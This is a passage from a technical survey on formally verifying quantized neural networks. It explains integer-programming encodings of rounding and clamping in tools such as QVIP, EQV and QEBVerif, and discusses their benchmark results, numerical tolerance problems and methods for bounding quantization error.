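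A 5-by-5 square has 576 possible positions in a 28-by-28 image, so a complete check takes at most 115,776 runs of the network. For ordinary grey-scale images, it is even simpler to try all 256 possible pixel values, which takes 147,456 runs. The theorem is more useful if the colour can be any real number.

Quantized graph neural networks can classify nodes in structures such as power grids. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* by Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) proves that verifying these networks is NEXPTIME-complete or coNEXPTIME-complete when every node also receives a summary of the whole graph. If the number of nodes has a fixed limit, the problem becomes NP-complete or coNP-complete.

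### Equal complexity does not mean equal running time

Alsmann and colleagues conclude from their results that sound verification of quantized networks is feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. NP-completeness does not establish this, because it guarantees only that a program can translate each problem into the other in polynomial time, and the translated problem may be much larger. If a solver takes 2^n steps on a problem of size *n*, a translation that squares the size increases the time to 2^(n²). For *n* = 10, the number of steps rises from about a thousand to about 10^30.

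Linear programming is also much less effective for verifying quantized networks than real-valued ones, because quantization makes each neuron's output change in steps. In a real-valued ReLU network, each neuron is either active or inactive. Once a solver has fixed this choice for every neuron, the network is linear and a linear program solves the rest in polynomial time. With real-valued arithmetic, the 96 hidden neurons in the test network of Henzinger and colleagues would have at most 2^96 such combinations, or about 10^29. In the 6-bit version, each neuron's output can take 64 values, so there are up to 64^96 combinations, or about 10^173. Good solvers avoid most of these combinations.

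Running times also vary enormously within a single problem class, as Jia and Rinard's speedups from changing only the training of binarized networks show.

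## Integer linear programming for multi-bit networks (2022 to 2024)

Two exact verifiers for multi-bit networks use integer linear programs instead of bit-vector formulas. QVIP, from 2022, handles networks whose scales are powers of two. EQV, from 2023, handles networks that use PyTorch's quantization scheme.

### Rounding and clamping as linear constraints

Take a neuron with a two-bit output, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Let *z* be its rescaled sum, including the bias, before rounding. If halves round up, the output changes when *z* reaches 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

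The threshold encoding uses three binary variables, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, which switch on at these three points. The output is *y* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃, with *b*₁ ≥ *b*₂ ≥ *b*₃ and

$$z \ge 0.5\,b_1 + b_2 + b_3 - M(1-b_1), \qquad z < 0.5 + b_1 + b_2 + M b_3$$

where *M* is larger than any value that *z* can reach. If *z* is 1.7, the only solution has *b*₁ and *b*₂ on and *b*₃ off. The constraints then require *z* to be at least 1.5 and below 2.5, and the output is 2.

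The half-step encoding uses one integer variable *r* for the rounded value and ties it to *z*:

$$r - 0.5 \le z < r + 0.5$$

Clamping takes two more steps, *m* = max(*r*, 0) and *y* = min(*m*, 3), each with one binary variable. For the maximum, the constraints are

$$m \ge r, \qquad m \ge 0, \qquad m \le r + Mp, \qquad m \le M(1-p)$$

They force *m* to equal *r* if *p* is 0, and to equal 0 if *p* is 1. The minimum works the same way. For *z* = 4.2, *r* is 4 and the output is 3.

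The half-step encoding needs three integer and two binary variables per neuron for both 2-bit and 8-bit outputs. At 2 bits, it uses no fewer variables than the threshold encoding, but at 8 bits the threshold encoding needs 255 binary variables per neuron. For a network with 110 neurons after the input layer, the 8-bit half-step encoding uses 330 integer and 220 binary variables, while the threshold encoding uses 28,050 binary variables.

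Fewer variables don't reduce the number of possible outputs, and the solver may still have to split the range of *r* many times. Much of the difficulty in both encodings comes from *M*, which makes the relaxed problem loose, as in the integer programs for binarized networks that Kim and Luedtke tightened. Both encodings use *M* only for the clamp, so if bounds on *z* rule out clamping, they reduce to constraints that keep the output within half a step of *z*, even in the relaxed problem.

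Both encodings treat ties exactly. At *z* = 1.5, the threshold encoding switches *b*₂ on, and the half-step encoding excludes *r* = 1 because *z* would have to be below 1.5. A chip that rounds ties to the nearest even number needs a small change. One can write *r* as 2*h* + *o*, where *h* is an integer and *o* is 1 if *r* is odd, and require

$$r - 0.5 + \varepsilon o \le z \le r + 0.5 - \varepsilon o$$

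for a small constant ε. An even *r* then accepts the ties on both sides, and an odd *r* accepts neither.

The constant ε is also needed for ordinary rounding, because integer programming solvers generally do not accept strict inequalities. The encoding replaces *z* < 1.5 with *z* ≤ 1.5 − ε. If the rescaling divides by 16, *z* is a multiple of 1/16, so any positive ε below 1/16 gives the same solutions as the strict inequality.

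### How QVIP encodes a query

Zhang and colleagues describe QVIP as the first verifier to reduce verification of multi-bit networks to integer linear constraints. QVIP uses a variant of the threshold encoding, with one binary variable for each possible output value. Exactly one of these variables is 1, and it selects both the output and the interval that must contain *z*. A 6-bit neuron has 64 binary variables and an 8-bit neuron has 256, but each neuron needs only four constraints.

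For a box around an image *u*, the input constraints simply limit each pixel to between *u*_i − *r* and *u*_i + *r*, cut off at the ends of the input format. QVIP also accepts three other kinds of region:

- To limit the total change, it adds a variable *d*_i for each pixel, requires −*d*_i ≤ *x*_i − *u*_i ≤ *d*_i, and limits the sum of the *d*_i to *r*.
- To limit the number of changed pixels, it makes *d*_i a binary variable that is 1 when the pixel differs from its original value.
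- To limit the Euclidean distance, it uses a quadratic constraint, which the solver Gurobi accepts.

Two of the printed formulas would make a tool unsound if implemented literally. The constraint that counts changed pixels prevents a changed pixel from taking the maximum value. For Euclidean regions, the interval analysis lets a pixel change by at most √*r*, although a distance of *r* allows one pixel to change by *r*. The experiments with QVIP used box regions, so neither mistake affects their results.

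The negated property holds when some other class wins. QVIP gives each rival class a binary variable, which is 1 exactly when the rival beats the original class, and requires at least one of these variables to be 1. Ties go to the class with the lower index, so a rival with a higher index must score strictly more. This rule matters more than it would with real-valued scores, because two classes often tie when there are only 64 possible scores.

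### Removing variables with interval bounds

Before calling the solver, QVIP computes an interval for each neuron's output and deletes the binary variables for values outside it. In Zhang and colleagues' two-input example network, the hidden neurons compute (9*x*₁ − 20*x*₂)/16 and (24*x*₁ + 17*x*₂)/16. The inputs are 10 and 2, and each may change by up to 4, so *x*₁ lies between 6 and 14 and *x*₂ between 0 and 6. The first neuron's output then lies between 0 and 8 and the second's between 9 and 27, so they need 9 and 19 binary variables instead of 64 each.

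The same example shows what the integer program adds to interval analysis. The output neurons compute (12*y*₁ + 5*y*₂)/16 and (13*y*₁ + 7*y*₂)/16. (The paper's constraints have 10 in place of 5, which does not reproduce its own output of 8.) Their intervals, 3 to 14 and 4 to 18, overlap, so interval analysis cannot determine which class wins. But before rounding, the second score exceeds the first by (*y*₁ + 2*y*₂)/16. Since *y*₂ is at least 9, this difference is at least 18/16, and two numbers that differ by more than 1 cannot round to the same integer, so the second class always wins. An integer program can prove this because it encodes both outputs as functions of the same hidden neurons.

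A larger allowed change widens the intervals, so QVIP can delete fewer variables. But it also makes counterexamples easier to find, which partly makes up for this.

### QVIP against bit-vector solving

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 networks with 8-bit inputs and 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits for weights and activations. They trained 11 with quantization-aware training and took the other two from the benchmarks of Henzinger and colleagues. The 12 MNIST networks were 96.8% to 97.6% accurate. Their reported sizes of 858 to 894 neurons include 784 input pixels, and the largest have only 100 hidden neurons.

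The comparison with the bit-vector tool of Henzinger and colleagues used the 6-bit networks, with a limit of two hours per question and one processor thread for each tool. Each table cell shows the share of questions settled by the bit-vector tool, followed by the share settled by QVIP.

| Data set and hidden layers | Change of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 | 100% / 100% | 93.9% / 100% | 72.9% / 100% | 54.6% / 100% |
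| MNIST, 100 | 83.7% / 100% | 22.0% / 97.0% | 4.2% / 94.8% | 0% / 80.8% |
| MNIST, 64 and 32 | 42.0% / 98.0% | 6.1% / 85.7% | 0% / 43.8% | 0% / 20.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 | 87.4% / 100% | 81.1% / 100% | 60.4% / 100% | 40.9% / 97.7% |

The bit-vector tool took 13.7 hours in total on the questions it settled. QVIP took less than two and a half minutes on the same questions, about 340 times faster. The speedup ranged from 24 to almost 3,900 times across rows of the original results. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else expressions in the bit-vector formulas and their binary representation of numbers slow down the SMT solver.

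The table also casts doubt on an earlier result from Henzinger and colleagues. The bit-vector tool's success rates on their two networks nearly match the ones they published. But their paper describes hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, while Zhang and colleagues list only the layer of 64. If the QVIP paper is right, the earlier results are for a smaller network than reported. On a network with both layers, the bit-vector tool settled fewer than half of the questions even for the smallest change.

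QVIP, too, had difficulty with a second hidden layer. On the network with two hidden layers, it settled 20.4% of the questions for a change of 4 with one thread and 24.5% with 28. Extra threads helped most on difficult questions and slightly slowed down easy ones. Both tools failed to settle one Fashion-MNIST question even with a limit of 24 hours.

### More bits and larger changes

In the experiments, networks with 8 and 10 bits were usually much easier for QVIP to verify than those with 4 and 6, even though each extra bit doubles the number of binary variables per neuron. The table shows the share of questions QVIP settled with 28 threads on the MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

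| Bits | Change of 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 44.9% | 26.0% | 32.7% | 75.0% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 24.5% | 4.0% | 10.2% | 29.8% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a change of 6, QVIP took half a second per image on average on the 8-bit network, but about an hour for each of the few questions it settled on the 6-bit network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to robustness. Questions are hardest when the allowed change is close to the largest one the network can withstand. A proof is easy well below this limit, and a counterexample is easy to find well above it. The networks with more bits were about as accurate but more robust, so most of the tested changes were well below their limit.

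This differs from the finding of Giacobbe and colleagues that robustness does not always increase with the number of bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Giacobbe and colleagues rounded networks after training, whereas the QVIP networks were trained with rounding in place. Zhang and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of architecture and bit width, so the trend may not hold for other training runs.

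### The largest robust radius

QVIP can also find the largest change *r* for which a network is robust around an image. Maximizing *r* directly in the integer program worked only for small networks, so QVIP runs a series of yes-or-no robustness checks instead. It first checks a change of 1, then raises the upper limit in fixed steps until the network is no longer robust, and finally uses binary search within the last step. If the largest *r* is 13 and the search starts at 10 with steps of 10, QVIP checks 1, 10, 20, 15, 12, 13 and 14.

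The halving is valid because every smaller box lies inside the larger ones, so a network that is robust for one radius is robust for all smaller ones. It also gives an exact answer, since the radius must be an integer.

With a limit of two hours per image, QVIP found the radius for 68 of 100 images on the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons and for 59 on its 4-bit version. Successful searches took about 17 minutes on average. The average radius was 9 for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit one, but these averages are not strictly comparable because each covers only the images for which that network's search finished.

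### Networks as PyTorch quantizes them

PyTorch's quantization scheme allows arbitrary real scales, and each tensor can have its own zero point. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents EQV, a tool built for this scheme. Mistry, Saha and Biswas had published a mixed-integer encoding, which keeps some variables real, in the same year as QVIP. Huang and colleagues used only integer variables, which they had found easier for the solver.

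A neuron with integer inputs *x*_i and weights *w*_i computes

$$y = \text{clip}\left(\left\lfloor z_y + \frac{s_w s_x}{s_y}\sum_i (w_i - z_w)(x_i - z_x) + b \right\rceil,\; \text{lo},\; \text{hi}\right)$$

where *s*_w, *s*_x and *s*_y are the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs, the *z* terms are their zero points, and *b* is the bias in output units. Suppose the scales are 0.01, 0.004 and 0.02, the output zero point is 30, the sum is 5,300 and the bias is 0. The factor in front of the sum is 0.002, so the value before rounding is 30 + 10.6 = 40.6. It rounds to 41, which represents 0.02 × (41 − 30) = 0.22. The ReLU cuts off values below the zero point, so the lower limit of the clip is 30 instead of 0.

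EQV represents the rounding and clipping with the half-step encoding. It uses seven variables per neuron at any bit width, whereas QVIP uses 257 at 8 bits. EQV also merges batch normalization into the preceding layer's weights and bias, as quantization software does, so batch normalization needs no separate constraints.

### Bounds before solving and a search for counterexamples

The integer program can in principle settle every question by itself, but Huang and colleagues added two faster methods to it.

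To compute bounds, they extended Marabou with support for rounding and clipping. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, so the bounds widen by that much. Clipping to the range from 0 to 255 takes two ReLUs:

$$m = \text{ReLU}(r), \qquad y = 255 - \text{ReLU}(255 - m)$$

For *r* = 300, *m* is also 300, so the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is 255. Writing clipping this way lets Marabou apply its existing ReLU methods, which give tighter bounds than plain intervals. Sometimes these bounds prove the property on their own. Otherwise, they fix some neurons and narrow the ranges of others in the integer program.

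The search for counterexamples follows gradients, which rounding normally reduces to zero. Simply leaving out the rounding would make each layer's values drift away from those of the quantized network. Huang and colleagues therefore built a floating-point copy of the network and replaced each rounding with

$$\text{round}(x) + x - \text{detach}(x)$$

The function detach returns *x* unchanged but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant when it computes gradients, so the expression has the value of round(*x*) and the gradient of *x*. The search starts from the original image and takes seven steps. Each step changes every pixel by a seventh of the allowed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. If the search finds a misclassified image, the integer program is unnecessary.

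### What each component contributed

Huang and colleagues tested the tool on seven MNIST networks quantized with PyTorch's default static post-training scheme. Five were fully connected, and two had a single convolutional layer, one with four channels and the other with two. For each network and radius, they ran 100 test images with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The table shows how many of the 100 images each version of the tool settled. The three numbers in each cell are for the integer program alone, the integer program with bounds, and all three methods together.

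| Network | Change of 4 | Change of 8 | Change of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 93, 93, 98 | 43, 40, 85 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 93, 97, 97 | 23, 62, 68 | 2, 6, 27 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 5, 92, 95 | 0, 22, 28 | 1, 1, 46 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 33, 89, 90 | 1, 38, 45 | 1, 1, 50 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 3, 84, 85 | 0, 11, 13 | 0, 0, 22 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 6, 100, 100 | 16, 95, 96 | 54, 89, 90 |
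| Convolutional, 2 channels | 7, 98, 99 | 10, 91, 97 | 7, 45, 79 |

For small changes, nearly all the improvement came from the bounds. On the four-channel network, the total time for a change of 4 fell from almost eight hours to less than four minutes, even though each timeout counted as only 300 seconds. For large changes, the bounds became too loose to help on most fully connected networks, and the gradient search found counterexamples that the integer program had not found within the time limit.

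Running the integer program and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%. With a 30-minute time limit, the plain integer program sometimes settled many more questions, but the full tool improved only slightly.

With the longer limit, EQV proved the network with two layers of 512 neurons robust on 88 of the 100 images for a change of 4, and found a counterexample for one. For a change of 8, it proved robustness for 16 and left 82 undecided. Huang and colleagues describe this network as more than twice as large as any that earlier exact tools had handled, which is true if input pixels are counted. It has 1,024 hidden neurons, about ten times as many as the 100 in the largest QVIP network.

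This still appears to be the largest exact result for a multi-bit network. Later work such as *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) and the error analysis by Debbas and colleagues addresses different questions.

### The comparison between EQV and QVIP

Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP on networks with one and two layers of 100 neurons. On the single-layer network, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images for a change of 4 and on all 100 for a change of 8. EQV had no timeouts for a change of 4 and two for a change of 8. They cautioned that the comparison is only for reference, because QVIP cannot read PyTorch's format, so the two tools verified networks with different weights and arithmetic.

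The results in the QVIP paper show how much this can matter. QVIP settled every question about an 8-bit network of the same shape for changes of up to 10, in less than a second on average. The gap between the two QVIP results is larger than the gap between the tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of which encoding is faster.

### Robustness before and after quantization

Huang and colleagues also compared the quantized networks with their real-valued originals. On the convolutional network with four channels, for a change of 8, they reported that only the original was robust on 23 images and only the quantized network was robust on 19. If these figures are correct, a proof of the original's robustness would not have held for the deployed quantized network on almost a quarter of the images.

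However, these figures look suspicious, because an 8-bit network normally behaves much like its original and the two should share far more images with counterexamples. The quantized network had counterexamples for 33 images in total, so only 10 of these could also have had one in the original. The original would then have had counterexamples for about 29 images, and two unrelated sets of 33 and 29 images out of 100 would share about 10 by chance. For a change of 12, the same calculation gives 41 shared images, with 39 expected by chance. One possible explanation is that the two versions were not tested on the same images.

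### Whether the library runs the encoded network

EQV's formula has the same structure as PyTorch's quantization scheme, but a proof applies to the PyTorch network only if the library produces the same integers as the formula. Several details could make the integers differ, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report a test that compares the formula with the library on a large set of inputs.

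Both encodings assume that the weighted sum is exact. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) proves that it is exact for two ways of multiplying 8-bit integers on ARM processors, for sums of up to 131,072 products. On some x86 processors, however, one instruction adds pairs of products and caps the result at 32,767. The products 200 × 90 and 210 × 90 add up to 36,900, so the result is 4,133 too low. Newer x86 processors have an instruction without this cap. On older ones, limiting both factors to 7 bits avoids the problem, because the sum of two products is then at most 2 × 127 × 127 = 32,258.

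The EQV paper treats the bias as a quantized number in output units. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), TensorFlow Lite stores biases as 32-bit integers at the much finer scale of the running total, and PyTorch keeps them in floating point. If EQV rounds the bias to a whole output step, the bias can be off by up to half a step before the neuron rounds its result.

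The encoding multiplies the sum by a real-valued rescaling factor, while a library uses floating-point arithmetic or an integer multiplication and a shift. The results can differ slightly, which matters if the value is very close to a rounding tie. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compared two GPU programs for the same 8-bit layers in two language models. With the models' real scales, the programs gave identical results on only 18 of 448 layers, although only about five outputs in a million differed. When the scales were powers of two, as in QVIP, the programs agreed on all 448.

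Using powers of two as scales does not guarantee that a network will predict the same class on every device. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit image classifier with fixed scales on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer routines predicted the same class for all 1,000 images, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. After Shin changed all the scales to powers of two, one pair's agreement fell from 958 to 869 or 919, depending on how the scales were rounded. The library did not turn the multiplication into an exact shift, and the coarser scales made the differences larger. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no differences between similar ARM processors, but they used other models and software versions.

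QVIP and EQV round values halfway between two integers up, whereas PyTorch's ordinary rounding function rounds them to the nearest even number. These ties are rare with arbitrary scales but common with power-of-two scales. In QVIP's 6-bit networks, the first hidden layer discards nine bits and later layers discard five, so if the sums are evenly spread, about one in 512 is a tie in the first hidden layer and about one in 32 in later layers.

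### The solver's own tolerance

Gurobi computes in floating point. By default, it accepts constraint violations of up to 10^-6 and treats a value within 10^-5 of an integer as that integer. Large values of *M* magnify these errors. If *M* is a million, a binary variable of 0.00001 counts as 0 but loosens its constraint by 10 output steps. The QVIP paper calls for an "extremely large" *M*, but the smallest value that the bounds allow would be safer.

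The choice of ε is a bigger problem for EQV than for QVIP. With power-of-two scales, sums come no closer to a tie than a known fraction, but with arbitrary scales they can come much closer than the rescaling factor suggests. If the factor is 0.003 and the other terms are 0, a sum of 833 gives 2.499, only 0.001 below the tie. With ε = 0.002, EQV's rounding constraints rule out both *r* = 2, because 0.499 exceeds 0.498, and *r* = 3, because it is 0.501 away. This sum then has no solution, so the verifier would exclude every input that produces it, including any counterexample.

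A neuron with 784 inputs can have tens of millions of different sums, and some probably lie within 10^-7 of a tie. A safe ε would then be smaller than the solver's tolerance. Huang and colleagues write that one can find a suitable ε from the rescaling factor because the sum is an integer, but they do not give the values they used.

Rounding in this kind of solver may have contributed to the false proofs that Jia and Rinard obtained from MIPVerify. Neither QVIP nor EQV produces a certificate that a separate program could check.

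A small change to the half-step encoding would cover both ties and differences in rescaling. If the library's value before rounding is within δ of the exact one, its rounded result always satisfies

$$-0.5 - \delta \le r - z \le 0.5 + \delta$$

These constraints need no ε and allow both neighbouring integers when *z* is close to a tie. A proof would then hold for every library whose error stays below δ, whichever way it rounds ties, provided that δ also allows for the solver's tolerance. However, verification is incomplete, because the solver could combine roundings that no single library would produce and report a false counterexample.

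## Bounding the effect of quantization error and flipped bits (2023 to 2026)

A quantized network is usually a close copy of a trained network that may already have been verified, so a proof about the copy can build on results about the original. A verifier can prove that the original network classifies every input in a region correctly with some margin, and then prove that quantization changes the scores too little to overcome that margin. Existing tools for real-valued networks can do the first step, while the second requires a bound on the quantization error.

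Suppose that on every input in the region, quantization changes the correct class's score by less than ε_g and the score of a rival class *j* by less than ε_j. If the original margin between the two classes is *m*(*x*), the quantized margin satisfies

$$\hat m(x) > m(x) - \varepsilon_g - \varepsilon_j$$

If no score changes by as much as ε, an original margin of 2ε over every rival is enough.

In the earlier example, with the margin 0.37*a* + 0.37*b* − 0.63*c*, the proof succeeds with five fractional bits because the error bound of 0.068 is below the smallest real-valued margin of 0.073. With four bits, the error bound is 0.137, which guarantees only that the margin is above −0.064. The proof therefore fails, even though the smallest margin of the four-bit version is 0.078.

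A failed bound therefore does not show that the quantized network misclassifies anything. The approach also can't prove the quantized network robust when the original is not, even if the quantized one is. Exact bit-level verification has neither limitation, but it takes much longer. Error bounds are also useful on their own for networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, because the size of the deviation matters there.

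### Following the difference layer by layer

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) describe *QEBVerif* as the first sound and complete verifier of error bounds for networks whose weights and activations are both quantized. An earlier method based on semidefinite programming handled only tiny networks, with one input and ten neurons per hidden layer.

The simplest way to bound the error is to compute the range of each network's output and subtract one range from the other. The result is very loose because it includes cases where the two networks receive different inputs from the region. QEBVerif instead computes a range for the difference between the two networks at every layer. It takes this idea from ReluDiff, a 2020 tool by Paulsen and colleagues that compares two networks of the same shape but cannot handle quantized activations.

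If *w* and *x* are a weight and an input in the original network, and *w̃* and *x̃* are the values that their quantized versions represent, then

$$\tilde w\tilde x - wx = \tilde w(\tilde x - x) + (\tilde w - w)\,x$$

The first term is the error carried over from the previous layer, and the second is the error in the weight. Rounding the neuron's sum adds an error of at most half a quantization step in either direction.

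Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The original network computes *h*₁ = ReLU(1.2*x*₁ − 0.2*x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(−0.7*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂) and the output 0.3*h*₁ + 0.7*h*₂. In the quantized version, the weights and hidden values are multiples of 0.25, so 1.2 becomes 1.25 and −0.2 becomes −0.25.

The first integer input ranges from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. The quantized network reads these integers as multiples of 1/16, while the original receives multiples of 1/15 so that the four-bit range from 0 to 15 covers 0 to 1. An integer input of 12 is therefore 0.75 in one network and 0.8 in the other. For the first hidden neuron, the difference between the networks has three parts:

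| Source of the difference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | −0.059 | −0.022 |
| Weights | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Rounding of the sum | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 | 0.133 |

Subtracting the two networks' ranges would give an interval four times as wide. The original neuron's value lies between 0.36 and 0.92 and the quantized neuron's between 0.25 and 1, so subtraction gives −0.67 to 0.64.

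The activation functions complicate this because the original network uses a ReLU while the quantized one uses a clamp. Over the region, an original neuron can be always active, always inactive or sometimes active. A quantized neuron has six possibilities, since its sum can also reach the clamp's upper limit. QEBVerif needs a sound rule for each of the 18 combinations, compared with nine for two ReLUs. In the example, the second neuron's difference before activation lies between −0.204 and 0.123. After activation, the original neuron is at most 0.2 and the quantized one is at least 0, so the rule raises the lower bound to −0.2.

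This procedure gives a range of −0.245 to 0.118 for the output difference. The region contains only 49 inputs, and running both networks on all of them gives differences from −0.152 to 0.002. The bound is therefore valid but much wider than necessary.

### Symbolic bounds and the exact stage

Some of this slack arises because the interval version considers each source of error separately. To get the lowest total for the first neuron, it uses *x*₁ = 0.8 for the input error but *x*₁ = 0.4 for the weight error. QEBVerif's symbolic version avoids this by writing both networks' values as linear functions of the same inputs before subtracting. The lowest possible difference for the neuron is then

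$$-0.028\,x_1 - 0.034\,x_2 - 0.125$$

With *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.6, this is −0.168, compared with −0.194 before. The highest difference falls from 0.133 to 0.107.

The symbolic version can give looser bounds at the output. When a neuron is active on only part of the region, this version must bound the activation function with straight lines above and below, and it does so separately for each network. In the example, its output range is −0.197 to 0.205, which is tighter at the lower end but looser at the upper end. Both versions give valid ranges, so a user could run both and combine the tighter ends into −0.197 to 0.118.

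If the range does not prove the required bound ε, QEBVerif encodes both networks in one mixed-integer linear program. The program uses integer variables to represent rounding and clamping in the quantized network, much as verifiers for single multi-bit networks do. It defines η = max(*d*, 0), where *d* is the difference between the outputs, so that |*d*| = 2η − *d*. The solver then searches for an input with |*d*| ≥ ε. The program also includes the ranges already computed for the differences between hidden neurons, which can help the solver rule out cases.

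In the example, interval analysis alone proves an error bound of 0.25, and the combined range proves 0.2. Proving a bound of 0.18 requires the integer program, which would find no violation. For a bound of 0.1, the program would return a counterexample such as the integer input (6, 8), where the difference is −0.152.

These proofs have two limits when applied to a deployed classifier. QEBVerif models the quantized network without rounding or clamping the output layer, so a device with 8-bit outputs can introduce further error there. Zhang and colleagues define error bounds for all outputs, but their property for classifiers covers only the score of the predicted class. The margin inequality also needs a bound for every rival class, so proving this property is not enough to transfer a robustness proof to the quantized network. A user could get the missing bounds by running the analysis for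 the other outputs.

### Results by bit width and radius

For ACAS Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested the analysis without the integer program on one of the 45 networks. They used five input points and five error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4, which gave 25 questions for each radius and bit width. The inputs always had 8 bits, but the bit width of the weights and activations varied. The table shows how many questions the symbolic version proved, then how many the interval version proved.

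| Bits | Radius 3 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 15 | 0, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | 10, 5 | 9, 0 | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | 24, 0 | 18, 0 | 8, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 10 | 25, 0 | 22, 0 | 9, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

The symbolic version works well with 8 or 10 bits and a small region. With 8 bits, the average width of its error range grew from 0.01 at radius 3 to 5.8 at radius 13 and 210 at radius 26. A range that wide is useless for proving a bound of 0.4, although a few individual questions remained easy.

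At 4 bits, the cruder interval version surprisingly proved more than the symbolic version. Zhang and colleagues explain that the symbolic version adds a large rounding error in every layer at this precision, and that these errors grow through six hidden layers. At radius 3, its average range was 146 wide, against 0.7 for the interval version. Subtracting the two networks' ranges did as well as the interval version in every cell of the table. One likely reason this worked at 4 bits is that many small weights round to zero, so the quantized network's output hardly varies over the region. If so, the bound is easy to prove partly because quantization has removed much of the network's behaviour.

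The MNIST tests used five networks, 30 images, a radius of 3 and error bounds from 1 to 8, giving 150 questions per network and bit width. The next table shows the average width of the error range at 8 bits for each method, and the number of questions the symbolic version proved at three bit widths.

| Hidden layers | Subtraction | Interval | Symbolic | Proved, 4 bits | Proved, 6 bits | Proved, 8 bits |
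|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 24.6 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 3.48 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 32.4 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226 | 226 | 6.20 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Depth affected the bounds more than width did. The network with two layers of 512 neurons was easier than the one with three layers of 100, whereas decision diagrams for binarized networks depend mainly on layer width. The largest network has almost 4 million parameters and 4,096 hidden neurons, four times as many neurons as the largest network on which EQV proved robustness exactly. The symbolic analysis reached no conclusion for most questions about this network, and took about four and a half minutes per question at 8 bits.

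Increasing the region's radius from 3 to 6 on the 6-bit networks reduced the number of questions proved from 130 to 96 for the smallest network, from 70 to 3 for the one with three layers of 100 neurons, and from 22 to 0 for the largest.

The full tool, including the integer program, ran on the first four MNIST networks and on the ACAS Xu network at the three smallest radii, for a total of 2,700 questions across all bit widths. The solver had an hour per question and up to 24 threads. The symbolic analysis alone proved 60.2% of the questions, and adding the integer program raised the share settled to 85.7%. Including the ranges of the hidden neurons' differences settled 79 more overall, bringing the share to 88.6%, but slowed the solver down on some questions.

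Zhang and colleagues also compared quantization error with robustness on the smallest MNIST network. The 8-bit version had small errors that barely changed between radii 3 and 7, and it was robust around more images than the 4-bit version, whose errors grew considerably. They suggest that error bounds could help an engineer choose a bit width. Their evidence comes from only two versions of one network, and Giacobbe and colleagues had already found networks whose robustness does not increase steadily with the number of bits. An error bound also doesn't include the margin, so a larger error can be harmless where the original network is very confident.

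### Zonotopes and a single step for rounding and clamping

Debbas and colleagues went back to analysing the two networks separately and subtracting the results, but they described each network's values more precisely than intervals do. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The original inputs in the example above become *x*₁ = 0.6 + 0.2*e*₁ and *x*₂ = 0.4 + 0.2*e*₂. Before activation, the two hidden neurons are

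$$0.64 + 0.24e_1 - 0.04e_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.1 - 0.14e_1 + 0.16e_2$$

Their sum is 0.54 + 0.10*e*₁ + 0.12*e*₂, which lies between 0.32 and 0.76. Intervals would give −0.04 to 1.12 because they do not track how the neurons' values depend on each other.

Linear layers preserve this form exactly, but rounding and clamping do not. The obvious solution is to approximate rounding first and clamping second, with a new noise symbol for each. Debbas and colleagues instead enclose the combined function in a single sloping strip

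$$y = \lambda x + \mu + e\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$$

where λ is the slope, μ the offset and *e* half the strip's height. This needs one new symbol per neuron instead of two.

The best strip depends on whether the range of *x* extends below the clamp's lower limit, above its upper limit, or both. Suppose a neuron's sum, measured in output steps, lies between −1 and 10, and the upper limit is 15. The output is then 0 for sums below 0.5 and rises in steps to 10. The method gives λ = 0.952, μ = 0.238 and *e* = 0.714. Approximating rounding first and then using the standard strip for a ReLU would allow the output to be up to 1.09 from the central line, about 50% further. Debbas and colleagues prove that no straight strip can be narrower than theirs in any of these cases.

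The strip still includes impossible outputs. When the sum is −1, for instance, it allows anything from −1.43 to 0, although the clamp can only produce 0. A constrained zonotope excludes such values by adding the conditions *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≤ 10. The analysis must then solve two linear programs for each output to find its lowest and highest error. If either takes more than two seconds, the tool uses the plain zonotope's bound.

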